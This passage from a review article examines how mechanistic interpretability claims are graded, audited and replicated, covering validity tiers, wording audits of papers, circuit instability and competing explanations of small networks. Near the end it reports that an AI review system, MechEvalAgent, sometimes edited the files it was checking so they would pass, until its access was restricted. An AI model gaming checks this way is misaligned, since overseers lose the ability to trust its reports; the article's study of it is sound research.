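| 3. Mechanistically supported | The parts reproduce the behaviour with little or no help, the effect is selective, and it recurs across at least two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds | A circuit for comparing years |
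| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, which also appears on new kinds of prompt or in another model size | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | The function of every component is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and tests just outside the stated scope show the mechanism failing | A one-layer network trained on clock-style addition |

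Two verdicts are outside this order. A claim is "Disconfirmed" if one of its specific predictions fails, if its evidence turns out to be an artefact of the method, or if the thing it names isn't a coherent concept. It is "Underdetermined" if rival explanations make the evidence about equally likely and no available experiment separates them.

The project illustrates "Underdetermined" with a circuit that fills in the names of a Python function's arguments. The circuit might track which name belongs to which argument, or it might copy from a fixed position. The project describes an experiment that would separate the two accounts, using prompts on which they predict different outputs, but notes that nobody has run it, so "not yet tested" would be a better verdict. If the results from the tiny XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues searched generalize, a great many circuit claims belong under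 "Underdetermined", including some that the project places in a tier.

The tier also depends on five kinds of validity:

- Construct validity: the claim is about a coherent concept.
- Internal validity: the evidence shows causation.
- External validity: the result holds beyond the conditions tested.
- Measurement validity: the instrument is trustworthy.
- Interpretive validity: the wording fits the evidence.

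Each of the five kinds sets a maximum tier for the claim, and the claim's tier can't exceed the lowest of these, so tier ≤ min(c₁, …, c₅). If four of the maximums are tier 4 and one is tier 1, the claim is in tier 1.

This weakest-link rule differs from both medical models. Hill let an enormous effect make up for missing replication, and under GRADE a very large effect can raise the rating of evidence that started low. Under this rule, the nickel refinery evidence would have stayed near the bottom because it had not been replicated at a second refinery.

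The rule suits a claim that is true only if several things are all true, though it can be too generous even then. If a mechanism has five steps and each is independently 80 percent likely to be right, the whole account has only a 33 percent chance of being right (0.8⁵). The rule works much less well for a single proposition with several independent lines of support, because one weak line doesn't cancel the strong ones.

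Besides a tier, a verdict must include the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap, the scope of the claim and the level of description, such as which parts are involved or what procedure they carry out. These details may be the most useful part of the scheme, since a reader who distrusts the tiers can still use them.

Mechanistic Validity's main pages name no author. There is no sign that outside researchers have used the scheme, or that anyone has measured whether two graders would agree. The project's own grades differ from page to page, which suggests that they might not. *Verdicts* puts the circuit for comparing years and an attention head that suppresses copying in tier 3. *Case Studies* puts both in tier 2, along with the Python circuit, which it moves there from "Underdetermined". *The Five Validity Types* reverses tiers 3 and 4, and says that no published paper has reached "Validated",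 although *Verdicts* and *Case Studies* both give that grade to the addition network.

Some of this may be due to pages that nobody has updated. Still, a reader who sees "Mechanistically supported" can't tell which version of the scale the grader used. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, which cites GRADE as a precedent, advises against trusting any audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. It also warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

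### Grading a noun feature

The project's running example is the claim that an SAE feature from layer 8 of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Small represents being a noun. In Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 1*, the evidence is that the feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the direction a noun probe uses, and that 18 of the 20 contexts that activate the feature most strongly are nouns.

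The claim qualifies for tier 1 because it names a concept, predicts that the feature will activate selectively on nouns, and comes with measurements. The main gap is that nobody has intervened on the feature. The scope is also limited to one layer of one model and a small sample of a standard text collection.

Both numbers leave room for doubt. The 18 nouns show that strong activation goes with nouns, but all 18 could be place names, so they don't show that nouns in general activate the feature. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends checking recall, which here would be the share of all nouns that activate the feature. The cosine is high, but the probe and the SAE both learned from the same model's activations, so both could have picked up something that merely accompanies nouns, such as word frequency, which the project lists as a possibility. The example also lacks the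 confidence interval specified in the project's own reporting rules.

Tier 2, "Causally suggestive", requires an ablation. The researcher first chooses a behaviour that should depend on recognising nouns, such as continuing a phrase like "the old dog" with a verb. Suppose the model does this for 200 phrases. It still does so for 120 of them after the researcher ablates the noun feature, and for 196 after they ablate a random feature. Ablating the noun feature changed 80 outputs and ablating the random one changed 4, so the claim moves up to tier 2, provided that the researcher names the ablation method.

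Tier 3 is an awkward fit for the example because it requires the named parts to reproduce the behaviour more or less alone, and a single direction can't continue a phrase without the rest of the model. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features accepts steering as a form of sufficiency instead, but notes that researchers often steer at five to ten times a feature's typical activation, and the model may not work normally at that level. The researcher would also have to show that ablating the feature does little to other behaviours, and that word frequency doesn't explain the effect.

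The weakest-link rule might even undo the move to tier 2. *Case Study* rates the reliability of SAEs as weak, because training a second one from a different random start gives a largely different dictionary. Under *Verdicts*, a claim that rests on unreliable measurement stays at "Proposed". But the ablation measured the effect of one direction, and that effect is the same whether or not a second SAE would have found the direction. The unreliability is a reason to doubt that the feature is one of the model's own units, but not that removing it changed 80 outputs.

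The route from tier 1 to tier 2 has a deeper problem. The noun claim is supposed to move up through ablation, but it is a representational claim, and Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* lists ablation among the experiments that can't support such claims even in principle. Ablation can move the claim up only if the claim changes from "this feature represents nouns" to "this feature affects what the model does after nouns".

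The tiers rank kinds of claim as well as amounts of evidence. Tier 1 is for representational claims, tier 2 is for causal claims, and tier 5 requires a completeness claim. A probe result that fifty teams had confirmed on fresh data would stay in tier 1, along with one that a single team had measured once. GRADE avoids this mixing because reviewers settle the question before they rate the evidence. Graders of interpretability claims could do the same by stating which kind of claim they are grading and rating their confidence in it separately.

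### Two meanings of "necessary"

Under Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, an ablation with a random control establishes that a component is necessary for a behaviour. In its example, ablating a circuit of 26 attention heads lowers a score by 0.73, compared with 0.12 for a random set of the same size. Joshi and colleagues put ablation on the second level of the causal ladder (intervention) but necessity on the third (counterfactual). They consider a component necessary if the output for a specific input would have been different without it. Showing this requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed.

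A paper that reports ablating the noun feature and calls the feature "necessary" would therefore meet the main condition for tier 2 under one scheme, but its wording would be one level too strong for its method under the other.

The two schemes also use opposite terms for the same result. Joshi and colleagues say that if changing a component shifts the output, the component is *sufficient* to shift it, and that necessity is harder to show. In Mechanistic Validity, an ablation with this result shows that the component is *necessary*, and sufficiency is harder to show because the component must reproduce the behaviour by itself.

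Most of this dispute is about vocabulary, and much of the rest can be settled with data. When the 200 phrases were rerun, this ablation changed the output for 80 of them, so the feature was necessary in those 80 cases on a case-by-case definition. Joshi and colleagues themselves recommend testing for necessity by corrupting a component, as a practical step towards closing the gap.

Ordinary readers are likely to understand a stronger claim, that the model can't produce the behaviour without the component. That claim is false for the noun feature, since 120 of the 200 phrases still got their verb without it. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* says that a positive necessity result doesn't establish the stronger claim. Authors could avoid this misreading by writing "ablating this feature changed 80 of 200 outputs, and ablating a random one changed 4".

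Medicine has similar disputes. An expert group on concussion in sport used the Oxford levels to review the evidence on whether repeated blows to the head cause a degenerative brain disease, and did not recognise a causal link. *Applying the Bradford Hill Criteria for Causation to Repetitive Head Impacts* objects that the Oxford levels are for clinical decisions and not for judging environmental causes. As with necessity, the grade depended partly on the choice of scheme, so a grade reported without its scheme is hard to interpret.

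### Prompts, patients and outcomes

Researchers can rerun a model on the same prompts with and without an edit, so they don't need to randomise, as a medical trial does, to make two groups alike. By GRADE's logic, almost every ablation would start at "high". The starting level would therefore do very little to separate strong evidence from weak, and graders would have to rely on the reasons for moving down.

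The result still depends on how the researcher makes the edit. In a worked example from *The Neuroscience Lens*, a researcher removes one attention head's contribution in three ways. The model's preference for the right answer falls by about 2.1 points when the contribution is set to zero, 1.2 when it is set to its average, and 0.8 when it is replaced with its value on another prompt. These are like three different treatments, and a researcher grading "removing the head" would have to specify which one the grade covers.

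The comparison is weaker for populations. A drug trial may recruit unusual patients, but they can be compared with a real population, such as heart attack survivors. Interpretability researchers often write their own prompts from a template. A thousand prompts of the form "the old dog" give a narrow confidence interval, but it applies to that template, not to the text people actually send the model. *The Five Validity Types* lists treating one set of prompts as the phenomenon itself, instead of a sample from it, as a recurring error in the field.

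It isn't clear whether the equivalent of a patient is a prompt or a model. A thousand prompts are a thousand observations if the claim is about GPT-2 Small, but more like a thousand blood tests on one person if it is about language models in general. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure to account for this. Researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on models they haven't used before. They then intervene, with controls and a dose-response analysis, and check whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data. Registering the prediction also makes it harder to choose favourable prompts afterwards.

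The largest difference from medicine is that interpretability researchers have not agreed on which outcomes matter most. The arrhythmia trial could overturn a plausible mechanism because everyone agreed that deaths mattered more than extra beats. Many circuit studies measure the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. If an ablation cuts that gap from 3 to 1 on every prompt, it removes two thirds of the effect by this measure, but the model still scores the right answer higher every time, so its accuracy doesn't change.

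For some claims, researchers could agree on an outcome that matters more directly, as survival does in medicine. For refusal, it might be how often someone who asks for dangerous instructions gets instructions that work. Under GRADE, a study that counted only apologies would be indirect evidence about that outcome and would receive a lower rating, even if the ablation was exact and the count perfect.

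## Audits of the wording of published papers

Most readers see interpretability claims in abstracts, with no confidence grade attached, and may take them to mean more than the experiments tested. Two 2026 position papers report audits of published work for this problem. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of individual claims with the methods behind them. Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions their causal claims need.

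### Scoring a sentence

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and placed each claim on the causal ladder twice. The method level is the highest level the experiment can support: 1 for observing activations, 2 for intervening on them, and 3 for a few demanding procedures, such as proving that a mechanism is unique. The wording level depends on the verbs and articles in the sentence. "Correlates with" is at level 1, "mediates" at level 2, and "encodes", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" at level 3. The claim-evidence gap is then

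gap = max(0, wording level − method level)

so a claim worded more cautiously than its evidence scores 0. The sentences below are examples from the codebook, paired with typical methods.

| Method | Sentence | Method level | Wording level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Sentiment information is linearly decodable from layer 6" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probe | "The model encodes subject-verb agreement in this subspace" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
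| Inspecting what activates an SAE feature | "This feature represents the concept of deception" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ablation | "Ablating these heads degrades performance" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Activation patching | "The circuit moves names from subject to output" | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The second sentence has a gap because "encodes" can suggest that the model uses the information. The last has one because "the" can suggest that no other circuit performs the task. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly warns that researchers shouldn't assign a meaning to an attention head just because its activity is decodable and removing the head changes behaviour.

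One of the 186 claims came from conceptual analysis and had no method to score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5 percent) had a gap. The gap was one level for 76 claims (41.1 percent) and two levels for 23 (12.4 percent). Because claims from the same paper aren't independent, the team resampled whole papers to calculate the 95 percent interval for the overall rate, which is about 44 to 63 percent.

The average rate per paper was highest for circuit discovery, at 64 percent across 16 papers, and lowest for applied work, at 35 percent across 7. Studies of where models store factual knowledge averaged 50 percent, but there were only three. Evaluation papers averaged 45 percent, and the mixed group of remaining papers averaged 47 percent.

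The strong wording was about as common in abstracts (72 of 135 claims, or 53.3 percent) as elsewhere (27 of 51, or 52.9 percent), so lack of space doesn't seem to explain it.

The audit's breakdown by method lists 36 claims at level 1, 150 at level 2 and none at level 3. Any sentence with a top-level term such as "encodes" or "the circuit" therefore had a gap, and the 53.5 percent figure is close to a count of how often authors used such terms. The observational studies look worst, since 23 of their 36 claims had the full two-level gap.

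Whether "encodes" belongs at the top is debatable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a concept that is "encoded" with one that is "used", so "encoded" there does not imply use. Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, two levels below its place in their codebook. As a sensitivity check, they cleared 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, and the rate fell to 47.0 percent.

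### Two papers held up as models

Joshi and colleagues name two papers as examples of good wording. The first, Chaudhary and Geiger's *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024), tests whether editing SAE features can change the country GPT-2 Small assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. Its main finding, that SAEs "struggle to reach the neuron baseline", describes how a tool performed under intervention and implies nothing about how the model works.

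The audit's other two examples from that abstract aren't findings. "Mediate knowledge" comes from the question Chaudhary and Geiger set out to test, and "useful for causal analysis" comes from a remark that the evidence on this point is underdeveloped. Later in the paper, they conclude from interventions that different subspaces of the activations "encode" a city's country and its continent. Under the codebook, that sentence would have a one-level gap.

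The second model paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), describes classifiers called probes that were built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It says that probes "may be a promising" safeguard and that they "fail to generalize" under important changes in the input. Both claims are about the classifiers' accuracy and don't depend on what Gemini does with the information the classifiers use.

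Both papers therefore avoid a gap mainly by not explaining the model, so they are little help to researchers who have an explanation to report. The codebook's level 2 verbs are more useful to those researchers. Joshi and colleagues mention an unnamed paper that describes facts as "stored" in some places and a component as one that "mediates factual predictions" in others. The second wording fits the paper's evidence.

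### Language models as coders

Language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, extracted and scored the claims in an interactive session with human oversight. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84 percent needed no correction. Most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, but two were about the method. Seven models from six developers, including Opus 4.5, then scored all 186 claims separately.

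Joshi and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their version penalises disagreements between levels 1 and 3 more than disagreements between neighbouring levels. Alpha passed the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance for the method level, which grades what a method can show (0.66), but not for the wording level, which grades what a sentence commits its author to (0.56). Even with a codebook, all seven models agreed on the wording level for only 34 percent of claims, compared with 70 percent for the method level.

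The seven models' gap rates ranged from 34 percent (DeepSeek V3) to 66 percent (Mistral Large) and averaged 51 percent. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9 percent of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5 percent in the original session. The interval of 44 to 63 percent reflects only the choice of papers, so it understates the uncertainty. "Between a third and two thirds" is a safer summary than 53.5 percent. Agreement among the models doesn't show that they are right, since they trained on much of the same text and may have learned the same reading habits from it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison a consistency check.

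### Looking for stated assumptions

Lin and Liu began with ten papers chosen by hand to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder examined each paper, including its main text, and answered four questions about it. Two people then answered the same questions about 30 papers.

| Question | Answers for the 10 papers | Agreement on the 30 papers | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
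| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 0 with a basis, 2 without one, 8 only imply causation | 80% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Is there a test that could prove the claim wrong? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 | 0.40 |

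The last question is whether a paper offers evidence, such as a circuit's high faithfulness score, as support for a causal claim without stating what else must be true for the claim to follow. The coders disagreed on seven of the 30 papers. The answer was "yes" for 19 papers under a strict rule, which counts those seven as "no", and for 26 under a permissive rule, which counts them as "yes".

Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. However, their coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so they couldn't have found such a section. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes from the ten papers. The finding is believable for those papers, since such sections are a custom of econometrics that nobody had asked these authors to follow. The finding that six papers discussed their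 assumptions in part is more informative, because readers need to know the assumptions whether or not they have their own section.

Cohen's kappa, in the table, corrects the raw agreement between two coders for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. On the question about assumptions, they agreed on 17 of 30 papers, or 0.567. The agreement expected by chance was about 0.411, so kappa is 0.156/0.589, or 0.26.

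Kappa can also be low when one answer is much more common than the others. If two coders each answer "yes" for 90 percent of papers, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, so actual agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of only 0.44. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a second statistic for this reason. This imbalance may explain some of the lower kappas in the table, but raw agreement on the question about assumptions was also poor.

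The coders used only two labels on that question, "partly" and "not at all", and the published kappa and alpha together imply that all 13 disagreements went the same way, with one coder seeing partial disclosure where the other saw none. They evidently had different thresholds for what counts as stating an assumption.

Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because coders would have easily recognised clear statements. They may be right, but coders working from abstracts could disagree just as much about papers whose main text is clear. A later recoding of the 30 papers agreed with the earlier codes barely better than chance on this question (kappa 0.08), and only a little better on validation scores (0.25).

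Agreement between coders was higher than Lin and Liu's in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of work on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents. Its trained coders read the full text of papers and reached 90 percent agreement on the main category, with a kappa of 0.87. Agreement was closer to Lin and Liu's in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an audit of how language researchers use human evaluators, at 81 percent on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

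### Comparing the audit with the originals

Lin and Liu name the papers they audited, so readers can check their descriptions against the originals, and several are wrong. They write that the best-known circuit study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), patched 10 attention heads. The paper describes a circuit of 26 heads, in 7 classes, that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Lin and Liu also write that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied features in GPT-2, but the model was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the layer under study.

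Other slips, unlike these, affect the argument. Lin and Liu write that Wang's team "never engaged" with the possibility of parallel pathways, but Wang and colleagues report "backup" heads that take over when the usual ones are ablated, and call them one of their most surprising findings. Wang's team also tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest tests. Circuit completeness is the first assumption on Lin and Liu's own list for activation patching, so it is hard to see why they answered "no" to the question about a test that could prove the claim wrong.

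Lin and Liu similarly write that Huang's team ablated single neurons and assumed that neurons were the right units. But Huang and colleagues swapped neurons' values between inputs to test whether the neurons carried the concepts that GPT-4 had assigned to them. They found little or no evidence that the neurons did, and ended by asking whether neurons are the right units. Bricken's team supposedly assumed that features are basic units, but they call their position "agnostic" on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

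The main example that Lin and Liu give, in which a perpendicular direction worked as well as the apparently correct one, also loses something in the retelling. The original result, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, is about a misleading direction made from two perpendicular ones:

v = (v₁ + v₂)/√2

The model's activations differ between the two prompts along the direction v₁, but this difference has no effect on the output. Activations along v₂ can change the output but normally have the same value on both prompts. Suppose the prompts differ by 4 along v₁. Patching along v, which combines the two directions equally, then moves the activations by 2 along v₁, which has no effect, and by 2 along v₂, which changes the answer. The patch has activated a pathway that was dormant on these prompts, although it seems to show where the model stores the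 information. Makelov and colleagues add that subspace patching isn't inherently unsuitable for interpretability, and give an example where further experiments supported the direction they had found.

These errors don't change the finding that the ten papers lack a dedicated section. But they weaken the answers that required judgment, especially because the misreadings of Wang, Huang and Bricken all make the authors look less careful than they were.

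### Strong wording and weak findings

Joshi and colleagues ignored hedges when they assigned wording levels, so "may encode" scores the same as "encodes". They wanted to measure what a hurried reader or policy-maker could take from a sentence, whatever its author believed. Coders noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with gaps, so hedged sentences account for little of the rate.

Qualifications elsewhere in a paper don't lower the score either. Wang and colleagues write that their circuit "performs" the task, which is level 3 wording for level 2 evidence. But they mention "remaining gaps in our understanding" in the abstract and report the failed tests in the introduction. A reader of the whole abstract would probably not think the explanation was complete. Neither audit tested what readers conclude, for example by showing them a sentence and asking which further experiments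 they would expect to succeed.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their rate of strong wording as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One paper they use as an example, without naming it, claims to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. They code this as a gap of one or two levels, depending on the experiment, yet several groups have replicated the paper's findings. Calibration depends on whether strongly worded claims fail more often than cautious ones. The team searched for replications of the claims it coded and recorded whether each replication succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. But it commented out the part of its analysis script that tabulates and tests those records, so the audit doesn't give a failure rate for strongly worded claims.

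## Repeat studies and conflicting findings

Researchers can repeat a study in several ways, so a failure rate for interpretability claims would depend on what counts as a failure. In the earlier example, a team cut a chatbot's refusals from 95 in 100 to 5 in 100 by removing a direction.

Another team could rerun the original code on the same model and prompts to check that the result is reproducible. If the code crashes or gives different numbers, the claim may still be true, but something is wrong with the code or missing from the report, such as a file, a software version or a choice of prompts.

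The team could also replicate the study by writing its own code and prompts from the published description. Failure would be stronger evidence against the claim, but it could mean that the original result was a fluke or came from a bug, that the team made a mistake, or that the description left out an important step.

A robustness check tests the same question but varies choices that another competent researcher might have made differently. For example, the team might set the direction to its average instead of to zero. If refusals then stay at 95, the original measurement still stands, but the claim must be narrowed to "setting this direction to zero cuts refusals".

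Researchers can still disagree about what a result means after it passes all of these tests, as happened with some of the simplest networks in the field.

### Two explanations of one small network

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them, x and y, and has to pick the permutation z that has the same effect as applying y and then x. The permutations of a set form a group, so the task is called group composition.

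Their explanation relies on matrices. Each permutation x has a matrix ρ(x), and multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their combination. On this account the network converts x and y to matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer z by

tr(ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For the right answer, the last matrix undoes the other two and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

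The evidence looked strong. In the main network, two scores of this form, from two sets of matrices, explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the outputs. Ablating the part of the hidden layer that matched the main product matrix raised the loss (the measure of error used in training) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in seven groups and two types of network, with four training runs of each. They wrote that they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits that networks learn on this task.

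Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same task and network design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but found no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed that each permutation contributed one of only a few values to a neuron's input. The permutations that contributed the same value formed a set called a coset, such as "all permutations that move item 1 to position 5".

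Suppose a neuron helps detect whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to position 5. Permutation y moves item 1 to an intermediate position, and permutation x then moves the item in some position to position 5. The combination moves item 1 to position 5 exactly when those two positions are the same. The network can test this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting one position's value from the other's. A difference of zero means the positions match. A neuron also outputs zero for negative numbers, so the network needs other neurons that subtract in the opposite order. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of item and position, it can identify the combined permutation.

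This explanation also had good evidence. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six, and over 99 percent of the neurons fitted the coset pattern at least partly. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks. The team then altered the networks in several ways, and the results matched the coset explanation's predictions. They too wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the networks.

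Stander's team could explain most of the evidence for matrix multiplication another way. For the main set of matrices, the trace in the formula is one less than the number of items that xy and z send to the same position. A network that counted matching positions would therefore produce the same pattern of scores as one that multiplied matrices. The ablations also fit both explanations, because both implied that the removed parts mattered. But Stander's team couldn't replicate the evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, so the two teams disagreed about some of the facts as well as how to interpret them.

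### What both explanations left out

The reconciliation came from Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. It is easiest to picture with four items, one at each corner of a tetrahedron. Every permutation of the items is a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners, and a matrix can describe it. Five items work the same way in four dimensions. Up to scaling, a typical neuron computes

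ReLU[d · (x⁻¹u) − d · (yv)]

where u and v are corners, d is a fixed direction, x⁻¹ reverses x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices that Chughtai's team found are what move the corners. There are only five corners, so each term can take at most five values, which are the values that Stander's team saw. The terms cancel when the combined permutation moves corner v to corner u.

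Wu and colleagues conclude that both teams described individual neurons correctly but did not explain precisely how they work together. Chughtai's team hadn't explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset explanation allowed many choices of values, including some that would make a network perform badly. The combined account also explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another, which was a puzzle in the original paper. The more common set needs 5 corners and 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

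Wu's team tested how complete the explanations were by writing programs that use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every pair of inputs. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and finds how far the right answer's score exceeds the next best. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than that limit.

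Of 100 networks trained on five items, the combined explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. Wu's team don't treat this as a refutation, because the way they translated the coset explanation into a program may have made the guaranteed accuracy too low. Their own combined explanation also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. Many of those visibly departed from it, so it covers only about half of the networks.

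Wu's team also repeated the coset experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53, for which the coset explanation had to be false. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no cosets of the kind the explanation needs.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutation networks | Accuracy, clock networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
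| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both types of network, including a drop in loss when absolute value replaced ReLU. Stander's team would probably have got these results whether or not the coset explanation was right, and training another thousand networks wouldn't have helped settle the question. A control like the clock networks takes little effort and could have revealed the problem in the original study.

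*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* uses this dispute as its main example and attributes it to inconsistent methods that made the two studies incomparable. This looks wrong, since both later teams describe their task and network design as identical to the original. The main problem was that two incomplete explanations predicted mostly the same results.

### Circuits as estimates

In larger models, the results themselves can change with a researcher's choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much this affects automatic methods for finding circuits.

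Some circuit-discovery methods apply activation patching to each connection in a model, using pairs of prompts, one normal and one corrupted (for example by changing a name). They average each connection's importance scores over the pairs and keep the connections with the highest averages as the circuit. Researchers want the average over all prompts of that type but have only a sample, so the circuit is an estimate, and a different sample might give a different one. Papers seldom report how much the circuit varies between samples.

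In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half its average. With a popular fast approximation, it was often larger than the average. Scores this variable can still give a usable average. If the standard deviation equals the average, the standard error over 100 prompts is only 10 percent of the average. But the scores are also used to choose which connections to keep, and a connection just above the cutoff in one sample of prompts may fall below it in the next.

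Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across three small language models and three simple tasks was 0.56 when they repeatedly resampled the same set of prompts, 0.79 when they generated new sets, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14 of them at an overlap of 0.56, and about 18 at 0.80.

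Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more on average than using new ones, though the averages aren't strictly comparable because Méloux's team didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks. The team suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust even though individual connections appear in some circuits and not others.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. The team tried seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using a task that requires completing a date range with a later year. The most central of the seven circuits had 28 connections. Another had 10, and the reported overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only 3. Yet each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80 percent of prompts. A researcher who had tried only one of these combinations would not have known that a very different circuit did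 as well.

Low overlap doesn't always mean disagreement, since one circuit can be a smaller part of another. A third circuit had 16 connections and an overlap of 0.57 with the central one, which implies that all 16 were among the central circuit's 28. On the other two tasks, this model's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82 percent of prompts. Few researchers would publish circuits that poor, so their instability is weak evidence about published circuits that people have examined by hand.

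Corrupting the prompts differently also produced different circuits, but each kind of corruption tests something different. A connection may matter when the input changes slightly but not when it changes a lot. Two circuits found with different corruptions can therefore both be right, if each claim specifies the corruption used.

Méloux's team recommend that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times and report the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.56 they found. They tested only one family of methods, and their measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by unimportant connections that vary. Using more prompts should reduce the instability that comes from sampling, but it won't help a researcher choose between explanations that fit equally well, as in the XOR networks.

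### Agents that rerun the code

Peer reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that does this for them. The agents run the code, compare it with the stated plan and conclusions, and attempt a replication without seeing the original report. They also test whether the finding extends to another model or new data.

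The team tried the system on 30 interpretability studies, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. One agent-written study concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis about a circuit. The circuit's score was −4.2 percent of the full model's, so on average its output slightly favored the wrong answer. Another agent-written study called a circuit important although ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random parts. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 that came out as 0.72 in the replication, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, a limit that was not disclosed.

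Bai and colleagues describe a different kind of problem in human-written work. One set of files lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. These failures of reproducibility aren't evidence against the papers' conclusions.

More than 90 percent of the 30 studies failed at least one check of reproducibility, which is less serious than it sounds. The checks include whether the code is needlessly repetitive, and some of the errors counted were ones the original agent fixed later in its work. A study also passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the system.

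Three experts from Bai's team used the same checklist and found 87 failures, though only one of them examined each study. The system found 67 of these failures and 51 others, and it agreed with the experts on more than 80 percent of judgments. When the team stopped it from running code, agreement fell to about 45 percent. The experts rated the system's assessments highly, but nobody independent has confirmed the 51 extra failures. In early trials, the system sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, and the team had to restrict its access.

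### Published explanations as an answer key

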